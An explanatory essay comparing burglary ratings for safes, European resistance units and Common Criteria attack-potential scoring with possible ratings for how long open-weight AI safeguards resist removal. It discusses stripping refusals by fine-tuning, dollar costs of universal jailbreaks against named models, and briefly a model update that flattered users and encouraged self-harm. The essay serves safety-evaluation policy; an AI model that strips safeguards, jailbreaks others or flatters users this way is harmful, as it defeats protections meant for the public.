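# Security ratings for safes and chips as models for rating the safeguards of open-weight AI

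## What a resistance rating states

A resistance rating is a published statement that a product withstood a specified attacker with a specified budget, judged by a specified criterion of success. For example, test laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they withstand attack with named tools. Smartcard evaluators award points for the total effort an attack needs, under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. FIPS 140, a United States government standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys, has levels of physical protection against someone trying to open the device.

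Open-weight AI models, whose numerical parameters anyone may download, run and alter, raise a similar problem. Developers build in safeguards, for example to stop a model from helping a user make a biological weapon, but anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. Removal takes time, money and skill. If somebody measured how much of each it takes consistently, a developer could publish the figure with the model, much as a safe carries its rating on a label.

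### The parts of a rating

A resistance rating states a specific test result, such as "This safe withstood two testers with listed tools for 30 minutes." That claim is much narrower than "This safe is secure", but it is more useful. Every safe can be broken into eventually, so a buyer has no way to check a general claim of security, whereas a second laboratory could buy the same safe and repeat the test. A jeweller can also compare the 30 minutes with how long help takes to arrive. It is probably enough if an alarm brings a guard within 15 minutes, but not if the nearest police station is an hour away.

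A complete rating has five parts. The protected asset is what the attacker is after, such as the cash in a safe or the secret key in a chip. The attacker tier is a class of attacker defined by skill and resources, so a passing thief with a crowbar belongs in a different tier from a professional crew with power tools. The attack budget is what that attacker may use, measured in time, tools, money, data, computation or expert labour. Safe testers measure time as net working time, which counts only the minutes when tools are at work on the safe. The success criterion is the observable result that counts as a successful attack, such as an opening of a given size. The tested sample is the set of units that the testers attacked. It does not include the safe that a customer buys, so the rating covers that safe only as far as the manufacturer builds every unit alike.

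The number loses most of its meaning if any of these is left out. A safe that resists hand tools for thirty minutes is very different from one that resists a cutting torch for the same time. Without an agreed criterion, the manufacturer and the testers could disagree about whether a hole the width of a pencil counts. Even a complete rating only records attempts that failed, and better testers, or the same testers after a month of practice, might open the safe in ten minutes.

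A construction rule instead prescribes how the maker must build the product, such as with steel of a certain thickness or a lock of a certain type. An inspector can check this without attacking the product, which makes the rule easy to enforce, but the thickness implies resistance only to the tools that the rule's writers had in mind. A plain pass mark may well involve an attack, but its outcome is only pass or fail, so a product that barely passed looks the same as one that would have held for a day. The border between a pass mark and a rating is not sharp, because a graded scheme is an ordered series of pass marks, each with its attacker, budget and criterion written out.

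### Weights, fine-tuning and built-in safeguards

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its weights are the numbers that determine the prediction. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describe the weights as capturing what the model has learned. Training sets them. The training software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how far the predictions were from the real next tokens, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In its simplest form the update is

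θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old),

where θ stands for all the weights together, L for the error on the batch, ∇L for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for a small step size.

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller and more selective body of text. For example, a company might fine-tune a general model on its own manuals. Each fine-tuning step updates the weights once, using one batch. Researchers usually measure resistance to tampering in these steps, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Steps are an awkward unit because the cost of each one depends on the size of the model and of the batch. By the post's estimate, 10,000 steps on a model of about 7 billion parameters cost roughly $200. The same number would cost far more on the largest models, which have trillions of parameters.

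Researchers test whether an attack worked by running a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, before and after it. For dangerous subjects, the benchmark is a stand-in for how much the model could help someone cause harm. A model that answers virology exam questions correctly may or may not be much help to someone trying to make a weapon, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the relationship between the two muddy.

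Developers have three main ways to build a safeguard into a model's weights. In refusal training, they train the model on examples in which it declines harmful requests, but the relevant knowledge stays in the model. In unlearning, they use an algorithm after the main training to try to remove a body of knowledge or an ability while leaving the rest intact. In data filtering, they remove texts on the dangerous subject from the training data before training, so the model never learns from them.

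Filtering has a mixed record so far. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that it can build durable safeguards when developers filter out a whole scientific or engineering domain, but that it works less well against simple propensities such as toxicity or on narrower scientific topics. They also cite an ineffective attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. A model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer.

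That last result matters for the first part of a rating, the protected asset. Refusal training leaves the asset inside the model and blocks access to it, so the comparison with a safe is fairly close. A filtered model is more like an empty safe, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Part of the attacker's work is finding suitable text, though Casper and colleagues are unsure this will be much of an obstacle. A filtered model that answers well with a textbook at hand has failed if the asset is defined as "useful help with a weapon", but not if it is defined as "knowledge in the weights".

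### Why possession of the weights matters

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own computers, and users send text to it. The developer can use one filter to catch harmful requests and another to catch harmful answers. It can also watch for abuse, close accounts, or take the model down.

Most of this no longer applies once someone else has a copy of the weights. A filter is a separate program, so anyone running the model can leave it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such outside safeguards as trivial to disable, though still useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. Built-in safeguards are harder to remove because they are encoded in the same weights that make the model useful.

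But users can change those numbers, which is a large part of why people want them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count fine-tuning for neglected languages and specialised professional work among the benefits of open release. The same software that can teach a model Yoruba can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The forum post compares the designer's task to arranging a clock's gears so that a stranger with a toolkit can never make the hands reach a certain number.

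Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a designer can only hope to make the work sufficiently onerous. Makers of safes have always been in this position, which is the main reason to think that a graded rating suits open-weight models better than a verdict of safe or unsafe. The scale would have to start very low, however. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally erode a model's safeguards, so the lowest tier of "attacker" would be a customer who means no harm.

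A test of resistance is most useful before release, because a developer can stop offering an open-weight model but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which Casper and colleagues put at more than 3 million downloads a month.

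### Who asks for evidence before release

The UK AI Security Institute calls adversarial fine-tuning tests a crucial step for open-weight releases. In these tests, evaluators deliberately train a model towards harmful behaviour and then measure its worst-case capabilities. The institute considers audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing the risk. Casper and colleagues also consider tampering tests necessary, but found few. As of March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. There was no standard procedure, and researchers measured the attack budget variously in tokens, steps, computation or effort.

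Counter-terrorism specialists made a similar demand in July 2026. They proposed that any developer releasing frontier weights first try to remove its own guardrails and publish the results. If the guardrails came off and the model was highly capable, the right response might be a controlled release or no release. The specialists said they knew of no major open-weight release with a published test of this kind, which seems to overlook gpt-oss. Their proposal contains no grades, and it does not specify who attacks, with how much money and time, or what counts as success. It comes closest to a rating in its complaint that a determined individual could strip a model's protections over a weekend. That complaint includes an attacker tier and a time budget, but the proposal does not build a scale from them.

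*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access, not grades of resistance. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open to download. For a frontier model that exceeds defined safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, they suggest giving the weights only to vetted researchers, as biomedical archives such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. Another option is a sandbox where people can work with the model without holding the weights. Some future models might not fit any tier. Ideally, they would write the standards for these decisions into formal international mechanisms such as ISO certification, but they consider that process too slow for AI. In the meantime, they look to government AI safety institutes for risk thresholds and documented test methods. A resistance rating could help decide which tier a model belongs in, but Özcan and colleagues do not suggest one.

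Tse and colleagues use "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warning. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. They want the triggers set more conservatively for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer has so few controls left after release. The lines sort models by the danger they pose, not by how long their safeguards would hold, so a weak model with flimsy safeguards could fall below every line.

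### The nearest things to a grade

One web search and three preprint searches found no explicit proposal to rate models the way safes or Common Criteria products are rated. The search was limited, so such a proposal may well exist. Several projects come close, such as *TamperTest*, which condenses a model's behaviour over a whole fine-tuning run into a single number for comparison.

The AI measure closest in form to a resistance rating appears in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports tests of four closed models by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. FAR.AI estimated the cost in dollars of finding a "universal jailbreak", a reusable way of getting past a model's safeguards that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain tested and $24 for the cyber domain alone. For Gemini 3.1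 Pro, it was under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

FAR.AI's figure includes all five parts of a rating. The asset is help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the attacker is a low-effort one using FAR.AI's toolkit, the budget is in dollars, the criterion is the three-quarters mark, and the sample is four named models. FAR.AI states that the result does not certify safety, and that for some models an expert attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Alongside the prices, it published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a pass mark that lists attacks any frontier model should withstand. FAR.AI measured the whole defended service, including outside filters, and its attackers never touched the weights, so a high price on this list is little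 evidence of how well the same model would resist attack as a downloaded file.

A more mathematical approach comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, who define what a certificate of tamper resistance would be. They take a family of attacks, a dataset that the attacker trains on, and a threshold ε for the model's error on that dataset. For a released model θ and one attack A, the hitting time τ(θ; A) is the number of fine-tuning steps until the expected error falls to ε or below. A certificate is a number B, calculated from some measurable property of the released model, such that

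B ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the family,

and the inequality must hold for every model in the class that the certificate covers. The threshold plays the part of the success criterion and the steps are the budget. The family of attacks does roughly the work of an attacker tier and its list of tools. The guarantee is much stronger than a safe rating, since it has to hold against the fastest attack in the family, including attacks that no tester has tried.

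The paper's main result is that the amount of harmful information in a model at release cannot in general supply such a bound on its own. This counts against any construction rule for AI that would award a grade for filtering out dangerous data. The definition also counts only the training steps themselves and leaves out preparation, as net working time does for safes. Anyone who wants a certificate in terms of cost therefore has to state separately what the attacker spent on preparation.

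## Burglary ratings for safes

A commercial safe sold in the United States may carry a label such as "TL-30", which refers to a test by Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American company that has tested safes for certification by attacking them since 1923. UL's standard for these safes is UL 687, *Burglary-Resistant Safes*. The current edition dates from 2011, and a revision in February 2020 updated only the title page.

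### The classes of UL 687

The label is an abbreviation of the test. TL means that the safe resisted tools, TRTL that it resisted torches as well, and TXTL that it also resisted explosives. The number is the minutes of attack. "X6" means that the testers could attack any of the six sides, whereas without it they attack only the door and the front face. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), from the organisation that publishes UL's standards, lists ten classes:

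| Class | Means of attack | Minutes | Area attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Tools | 15 | Door and front face |
| Deposit safe | Tools | None in the name | Door and front face |
| TL-30 | Tools | 30 | Door and front face |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and torches | 30 | Door and front face |
| TL-15X6 | Tools | 15 | All six sides |
| TL-30X6 | Tools | 30 | All six sides |
| TRTL-15X6 | Tools and torches | 15 | All six sides |
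| TRTL-30X6 | Tools and torches | 30 | All six sides |
| TRTL-60X6 | Tools and torches | 60 | All six sides |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, torches and explosives | 60 | All six sides |

"Tools" means different things in different rows. American Security's *UL Rated Safes*, a guide from a safe manufacturer, lists the tools allowed for the lower classes. In a TL-15 test, two testers may use chisels, punches, screwdrivers, picking tools, hammers of up to 8 pounds, pry bars of up to 5 feet, electric drills with bits of up to half an inch, grinding points and devices that apply pressure. In a TL-30 test, they may also use abrasive cutting wheels and power saws. TL-30 therefore doubles the time and adds tools. Because the TL-15 test excludes power saws, a TL-15 door could conceivably give way to one in much less than 15 minutes.

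The tests for the TRTL classes add torches. According to *Burglary Ratings*, a guide from the American retailer Safe and Vault Store, a jewellery shop might use a TRTL-15X6 safe. In the test for the highest class, TXTL-60X6, the testers may use 8 ounces of nitroglycerin.

Three means of attack, three durations and two areas allow 18 classes. UL uses nine of them, plus the deposit safe, and the nine can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. The door of a TL-30 safe held for 30 minutes against tools, but UL did not test it with a torch. A TRTL-15X6 safe held against tools and torches on every side, but only for 15 minutes. The better safe depends on whether the burglar has a torch and can reach the back.

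UL 687 also contains construction rules. According to Safe and Vault Store, a TL-15 or TL-30 safe must weigh at least 750 pounds or come with anchoring instructions, and it must have a UL-listed lock and walls equivalent to at least an inch of steel of a stated strength. It may have one hole for wires, no more than a quarter of an inch across. The rule for the walls is necessary because the main test in these classes is on the front of the safe, so a safe with a strong door and weak walls could otherwise pass.

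American Security also describes a wall test in which testers get five minutes and the full TL-30 tool set. The walls have to be at least as hard to get through as an inch of steel, which probably lets manufacturers use concrete and other fillings instead of solid plate. Only the X6 classes offer 30 minutes on every side, so a buyer who reads "TL-30" that way is overestimating the walls considerably.

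### Net working time

UL measures the minutes as net working time, so the clock stops whenever the tool comes off the safe. Suppose that two testers attack the door of a safe submitted for TL-15:

| Time in the room | What the testers do | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 minutes | Drill into the door | 4 minutes |
| 4 to 7 minutes | Change a worn bit | 4 minutes |
| 7 to 13 minutes | Drill again | 10 minutes |
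| 13 to 18 minutes | Look at the drawings and choose a new spot | 10 minutes |
| 18 to 23 minutes | Work at the hole with a punch and a pry bar | 15 minutes |

A 15-minute test can last 23 minutes. The safe passes if the door is still shut at the end and any hole is still too small to count as a breach. American Security notes that a five-minute test can easily take ten minutes or longer.

Timing the test this way makes results more comparable, because a safe doesn't look stronger when the tester is slow to change a drill bit or stops to rest. But the measured time leaves out much of what a burglar has to do, such as carrying the tools in, setting them up in the dark and stopping to listen for a car.

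The testers also know far more than most burglars. They have the drawings and engineering specifications, and about 20 minutes to plan the attack. Safe and Vault Store says they can also take a safe apart beforehand to see how it works. The company counts more than fifty kinds of attack, and the testers usually try the two or three that look most promising for that design. The test is fairly severe, but it could miss a weakness that the drawings don't reveal.

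For these reasons, the minutes on the label do not predict how long a burglary would take. Safe and Vault Store says that its safecrackers, who open safes for customers, often need between one and eight hours. The company sells safes and so has an interest in saying this, but the gap is plausible given how much the laboratory leaves out of its timing.

The testers succeed if they open the door, defeat the lock or make a hole of a certain size. For TL-15 and TL-30, American Security gives this size as 6 square inches, or about 2 by 3 inches. Safe and Vault Store refers in places to a "6-inch square" opening, which would be 36 square inches, but elsewhere on the same page it gives a range of 2 to 6 square inches for safes and up to 96 for vaults. The 6-square-inch figure also agrees with what UL publishes about its test for home safes. This criterion is more relevant to safes that hold banknotes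 or loose diamonds, which a thief can hook out through a small hole, than to safes that hold large objects.

### Safes for the home

Many of the steel cabinets that Americans buy for guns and jewellery come under another standard, UL 1037, for residential security containers. Until 2016 it had only one level, which required a container to resist a five-minute attack with common hand tools. Manufacturers wanted a way to distinguish their better products, and UL worked with them on a version with three levels, according to UL Solutions' *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017).

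Level one is still the old test. One technician attacks the container for five minutes with tools such as drills, screwdrivers and hammers. According to American Security, the hammers may weigh up to 3 pounds, and the container fails if the technician gets past the lock or makes a hole at least 4 inches across (about 12.5 square inches). At level two, two technicians have ten minutes and more aggressive tools, including carbide drills and devices that apply pressure, to make a hole of 6 square inches in the door or front face. American Security lists the same tools for level two as for TL-15, so level two is close to a ten-minute version of the TL-15 door test.

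Level three also allows two technicians ten minutes. The tools are again more aggressive, and the hole that counts as a failure shrinks to 2 square inches, according to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*. A smaller hole takes less work to make, so the test is harder for a safe to pass. A label that gave only the minutes would show no difference between levels two and three.

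UL may also drop-test containers of 750 pounds or less, to imitate a burglar knocking the container over to burst it open. It waives the test if the owner can bolt the container down securely and the manufacturer supplies instructions for doing so. The certified protection then depends partly on whether the owner bolts the container down.

### European resistance units

UL leaves the buyer to weigh tools against minutes. The European standard, EN 1143-1, does the weighing itself and expresses the result in resistance units. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition as a national standard, along with its tables of tools. After each attack, the laboratory calculates

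V = (Σt × c) + ΣBV

and rounds V up to the next whole number. Here Σt is the total time in minutes for which tools were at work, c is the highest coefficient of any tool in the attack, and ΣBV is the sum of the basic values of all the tools.

The coefficient depends on the tool's category. It is 5 units a minute for category A, which contains the lightest tools, 7.5 for B, 10 for C, 15 for D and 35 for S, whose tools testers may use only on strongrooms and their doors. It represents noise, smoke and anything else that makes someone more likely to notice the burglary. The basic value is a fixed number of units for each tool, and represents the difficulty of getting hold of the tool, bringing it to the site and knowing how to use it.

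For example, suppose that the testers break into the wall of a safe with a category C electric hammer for six minutes, and spend another two minutes unscrewing parts with a small wrench. The hammer has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25, and its chisel bit adds 4. The wrench is in category A, with a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0. The formula applies the highest coefficient to all eight minutes, so the resistance value is

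V = (6 + 2) × 10 + 25 + 4 + 0 = 109 resistance units.

The grade depends on two such values, one for partial access and one for complete access. Testers have partial access when they can pass a rigid block through the hole, for instance one with a circular cross-section 125 mm wide. For complete access the round block is 350 mm wide, or they can remove the door or open it far enough. The requirements for the lower grades are as follows, with the value of contents that a Malaysian annex to the standard suggests for each:

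| Grade | Partial access (units) | Complete access (units) | Suggested value of contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | €9,000 |
| I | 30 | 50 | €15,000 |
| II | 50 | 80 | €26,000 |
| III | 80 | 120 | €51,000 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | €88,000 |
| V | 180 | 270 | €146,000 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | €219,000 |

The annex lists the values as 9.00 to 219.00, evidently in thousands of euros. The scale for safes goes up to grade X, which requires 900 units for partial access and 1,350 for complete access.

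If the 109 units in the example were for partial access, the safe could reach grade III but not grade IV. For grade III, it would also have to withstand at least 120 units in the test for complete access. The hole for partial access has an area of about 19 square inches, roughly three times the 6 square inches that UL uses for TL-15, so minutes in the two schemes would not be comparable even if the tools were identical.

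The European standard times attacks much as UL does. The measured time includes freeing a stuck drill bit and lifting an electric hammer off the surface to change its angle, but not clearing debris or inspections that the team leader has authorised. For heavy two-handed hammering, the laboratory counts blows and converts them into time. Each direct blow with a category A hammer counts as one second, and one attack is limited to 250 blows, which reduces the effect of a tester's stamina. Only two people may work on the safe at once, and they may not run two electric power tools together.

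The standard requires testers to choose the attack that seems likely to give the lowest number of units, which isn't always the quickest attack. A value of 80 units could represent 16 minutes with a light hand tool, since 16 × 5 = 80. The electric hammer and its bit add 29 units before any working time is counted, so an attack with them reaches 80 units after about five minutes. At an isolated warehouse, a burglar who already owns the hammer has little reason to care about the noise. For that burglar the grade overstates the delay, and the owner can't work out the delay in minutes from the grade alone.

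A safe's grade depends on the coefficients used to weigh noise and equipment against time. The standard explains what the coefficients represent but not how their values were derived, so a committee probably chose them by judgement. A different committee could have set the coefficient for category C at 12 instead of 10, and some of the same safes would have received a different grade. However, the coefficients place every safe on one scale and allow a manufacturer to improve a product by a measurable amount.

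According to the standard's introduction, the results of manual tests, and whether another laboratory could repeat them, also depend on the testing team's skill. The introduction recommends that laboratories obtain accreditation and take part in cooperative tests. *Burglary protection for construction products and safes*, from RISE, a Swedish laboratory that offers tests to EN 1143-1, mentions yearly inspections by the national accreditation body. These measures should keep laboratories roughly consistent with one another, but they cannot ensure that two teams are equally inventive.

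In the main test, the crew may not pick or manipulate the lock. Each grade prescribes the number and class of locks, from a single class A lock at grade 0 to two class C locks at grade VI, and a separate standard, EN 1300, covers lock testing. Explosives and large core drills have separate optional tests with their own suffixes. To earn the suffix EX, a safe has to withstand a further tool attack after a charge has gone off inside it. Grade V requires 180 units for partial access to an intact safe but only 14 after the explosion.

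The 2012 edition added a gas explosion test for cash-machine safes of grade II and above, marked by the suffix GAS. A suffix lets the scheme cover a new kind of attack without changing the meaning of existing grades. But buyers have to know to look for it, because a safe without the suffix may be weak against that attack or may never have been tested against it.

### LPS 1175

LPS 1175, a British standard from the Loss Prevention Certification Board, covers security doors, shutters and enclosures. Its current ratings use a letter for the toolkit, from A (lightest) to H (heaviest), and a separate number for the minutes of delay. A door rated C5 withstood toolkit C for five minutes. The possible ratings form a grid of toolkits and delays.

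The grid does not rank C5 above or below B10. A shop owner in a town centre who expects burglars with power tools and police within a few minutes would choose a heavy toolkit and a short delay. A remote pumping station, far from the nearest guard, may need a much longer delay. EN 1143-1 would give both owners a single number that includes someone else's view of how much noise matters. Buyers have to do more work to use the grid, but they can take into account facts about their site that a standards committee could not know.

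### Insurers, alarms and response

Most buyers don't work this out themselves. An insurer may insist on a TL-rated safe for certain amounts of cover, according to American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, and a jeweller who wants the policy then buys the class the insurer requires. In *Safes 101*, written for an insurer of jewellers, Moore (2015) advises choosing a safe based on the value of the stock, the location and the likely growth of the business.

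Safe and Vault Store publishes a table of suggested maximum values that it attributes to years of conversations with underwriters. For a TL-15 safe, the maximum is $100,000 without a burglar alarm and $200,000 with one. For a TL-30 safe, it is $195,000 and $375,000. The table goes up to TRTL-30X6, at $500,000 or more without an alarm and $1 million or more with one. These are a retailer's guidelines, and no insurer has to follow them. An alarm roughly doubles the amount in every row. A TL-15 safe with an alarm has almost the same limit as a TL-30 safe without one, so adding an alarm raises the limit about as much as moving from a 15-minute door to a 30-minute door.

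An alarm helps only if somebody arrives before the burglar gets in, so the position of the sensor matters. A sensor that goes off at the first touch of a drill gives help as long to arrive as the safe can resist the attack. The rating hardly helps if the only sensor is on the safe's own door, because the burglar is already in when it goes off. EN 1143-1 allows for alarms by requiring safes of grade III and above to have a hole for an alarm cable or some other way to connect an alarm.

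If a shop without an alarm closes on Saturday evening and opens on Monday morning, a burglar has about 36 hours to work on its safe, and no UL class goes beyond one hour. Insurers still accept unalarmed safes, presumably because few burglars have the tools and skills of UL's testers, and few would stay all weekend even if they did. If so, the class of an unalarmed safe mainly indicates which burglars are likely to succeed, and the exact number of minutes matters much less.

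Suggested values also rise faster than tested resistance. In the Malaysian annex, which took its figures from a British insurance rating, the suggested value of a safe's contents rises from €9,000 at grade 0 to €219,000 at grade VI, a factor of about 24, while the resistance required for complete access rises by a factor of about 13. If underwriters want a similar expected loss at every grade, they must believe that doubling the resistance units cuts the chance of a successful burglary by more than half. That could well be true, since each higher grade also rules out some burglars altogether, but neither the standard nor the annex includes theft figures to check it.

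The guidelines also sometimes set a higher limit for a safe built to a construction rule than for one that has passed a test. Safe and Vault Store lists a "C-rate" safe, which is a box of half-inch steel with a one-inch steel door. No laboratory tests it. Its suggested limit with an alarm is $50,000, while a residential container that has passed the UL test gets $30,000. Underwriters apparently give more weight to an inch of untested steel than to a certificate showing five minutes' resistance to hand tools, which seems reasonable given how modest that test is.

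### Blaze's comparison with computer security

The computer scientist Matt Blaze thought his own field should envy these ratings. His paper *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (2004) argues that the makers of safes describe the attacker much more carefully than computer scientists do. They ask how long a safe takes to open, what resources the attacker needs and what evidence the attack leaves. Time is central to the trade-off in his account, and it also lets an owner combine the measurements, for instance by working out from the safe's resistance how quickly guards must respond to an alarm. He wrote that information security had nothing close to such metrics.

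The UL burglary classes do not measure whether a break-in leaves evidence. An entry is "forced" if the damage is obvious, "covert" if only an expert inspection would reveal the entry, and "surreptitious" if it leaves no trace. The US General Services Administration, which rates safes for federal use, considers these traces because a government office needs to know whether someone has photographed its secret papers, whereas a jeweller will notice an empty safe anyway. Its ratings against forced entry are only zero or ten minutes. Blaze pointed out that even a container rated at zero might take an hour or more to force open outside a laboratory.

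Blaze called the ratings guidelines, useful mainly for comparing one safe with another. A rating approximates a lower bound on the time a burglar needs only if tools and techniques stay the same, an assumption he thought perhaps tenuous. He also saw little use for it as an upper bound, since few burglars work under laboratory conditions. The label on an old safe reflects tests with the tools available when it was new, and portable grinders have improved since then.

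He also found that the lock could be the easier way in. Most commercial safes in the United States had "Group 2" combination locks, which UL considers secure against non-experts. A practised person can usually find the combination by feeling for tiny imperfections through the dial, which takes about 30 to 60 minutes and leaves no marks. "Group 1" locks are meant to resist an expert for at least 20 hours. Safe and Vault Store's list of requirements allows a Group 2 lock on a TL-15 or TL-30 safe. An owner can therefore pay for half an hour of resistance to power saws and still have a lock that a practised person could quietly open in about an hour or less.

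The number of combinations specified for these locks can greatly overstate the protection they provide. UL requires a Group 2 lock to have at least 1,000,000 combinations, which is the number possible with three numbers on a dial with 100 marks. But the standard lets a lock accept a number that is up to 1.25 marks off, so many neighbouring combinations are mechanically the same. Part of the dial is also unusable for the last number. Blaze calculated that as few as 51,200 distinct combinations might remain. If the owner followed one manufacturer's advice to avoid combinations that don't look random, the figure fell to 22,330, less than 2.5% of the nominal million.

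Locksmiths were furious with Blaze for publishing his account. Schneier (2005), in *Safecracking*, defended him and wrote that each profession had a lot to learn from the other. Secrecy about techniques hurts buyers, who can't easily judge a safe themselves and have to rely on the trade, the standards bodies and the insurers. A published rating with a known method at least lets them compare safes.

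Blaze attributed the success of safe ratings partly to slow change. Steel and concrete have well-understood properties, and the trade has had a long time to learn how people attack them. Software lacks this stability, and he doubted that anyone knew how to measure the security of the electronic locks then appearing on safes. More than twenty years later, Schneier (2025), in *Hacking Electronic Safes*, quoted a researcher who said he could open almost any lock of one electronic model without special hardware.

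This kind of failure was rare in mechanical safes, according to Blaze. Nearly every attack on them carries some risk of exposure, and few attacks are inexpensive, valuable and easy to repeat elsewhere. A burglar who has spent an hour on one safe usually has to bring the tools to the next and start again, whereas someone who has removed the safeguards from a downloaded model can copy the file. The time rating on a safe's label is useful largely because later burglars will need that much time too.

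## Common Criteria attack-potential scoring

Bank cards and passports contain chips that store secret keys. An attacker might need a month to work out how to extract the key from one chip, and then only an hour to repeat the attack on another chip of the same type. A single time rating like the one on a safe would hide this difference. Smartcard evaluators therefore score the first attack and its repetition separately, then add the two scores to get the attack potential.

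### Who evaluates what

Evaluators call the product they examine the target of evaluation. The developer describes the product and the protection claimed for it in a document called the security target. A licensed laboratory studies the design and attacks samples. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's findings and decides whether to issue a certificate. The aim is to make the results of independent evaluations comparable, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2023), part of the international standard that contains the Common Criteria.

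The developer chooses in advance which level of resistance to claim. In *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for tamper-resistant chips, the code AVA_VAN.4 corresponds to moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 to high. Evaluators do not have to look for weaknesses that only an attacker above the claimed level could use, according to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022). The certificate therefore shows only that the product passed at the claimed level.

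The European Union's scoring rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which entered into force on 29 December 2025, lists version 2 of the rules among the documents that apply to smartcard evaluations. Laboratories must use version 2 for evaluations that began on or after that date, and may finish older ones under the earlier version. The February 2025 text of version 2 carries an outdated notice that the Commission has not yet adopted it. ENISA's web page for the rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now offers a final text dated 16 December 2025 and has moved version 1.2 to an archive. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes replacing the scheme's parent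 law.

### Identification and exploitation

Identification is the effort of finding an attack and demonstrating it for the first time. It ends with a script that explains the attack step by step. Exploitation is the effort of repeating the attack on another copy of the product by following that script. ENISA assumes that a different attacker repeats the attack and has the complete script. This is the worst case for the defender, because criminal groups might well keep a profitable attack secret from their rivals.

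An attack succeeds when it gives the attacker access to an asset, such as a key or a PIN. Switching off one of the chip's sensors is only a step towards that. Evaluators do not have to complete every step, but they have to show that the full attack is realistic. For instance, if an experiment reveals a few bytes of a key, they need to explain how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by trying all the remaining values.

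Evaluators score six factors:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
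| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (other companies, under a non-disclosure agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (particular teams at the developer) | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (teams with a strict need to know) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
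| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| Special samples | Public or not required | 0 | Not allowed |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

Beyond the first hour, time spent on exploitation scores more points than the same time spent on identification, so protections that slow down every repetition of an attack raise a chip's score most. Identification time includes inventing the attack and building the equipment, which net working time in a safe test does not. For larger devices such as payment terminals, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) defines a day as eight hours of labour and divides the time a machine runs unattended by three. In its table, an expert adds 2 points to identification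 and 3 to exploitation, compared with 5 and 4 for a smartcard, so scores from the two tables are not comparable.

A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and user manuals, whereas an expert can devise new attacks or adapt complex ones. Someone who can operate a very difficult machine may also count as an expert. The rating for knowledge of the target depends on how closely the developer guards the information, and the table shows in brackets who has it at each level.

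Evaluators classify equipment mainly by its purchase price. Equipment that costs up to €10,000 is standard, from €10,000 to €200,000 is specialized, and above that is bespoke. A personal computer and a high-end graphics card are both standard, a high-end laser workstation is specialized, and an atomic force microscope is bespoke. An attacker who can rent a machine for a week may spend far less than its purchase price, so ENISA allows evaluators to reconsider the bespoke label for equipment that can be rented.

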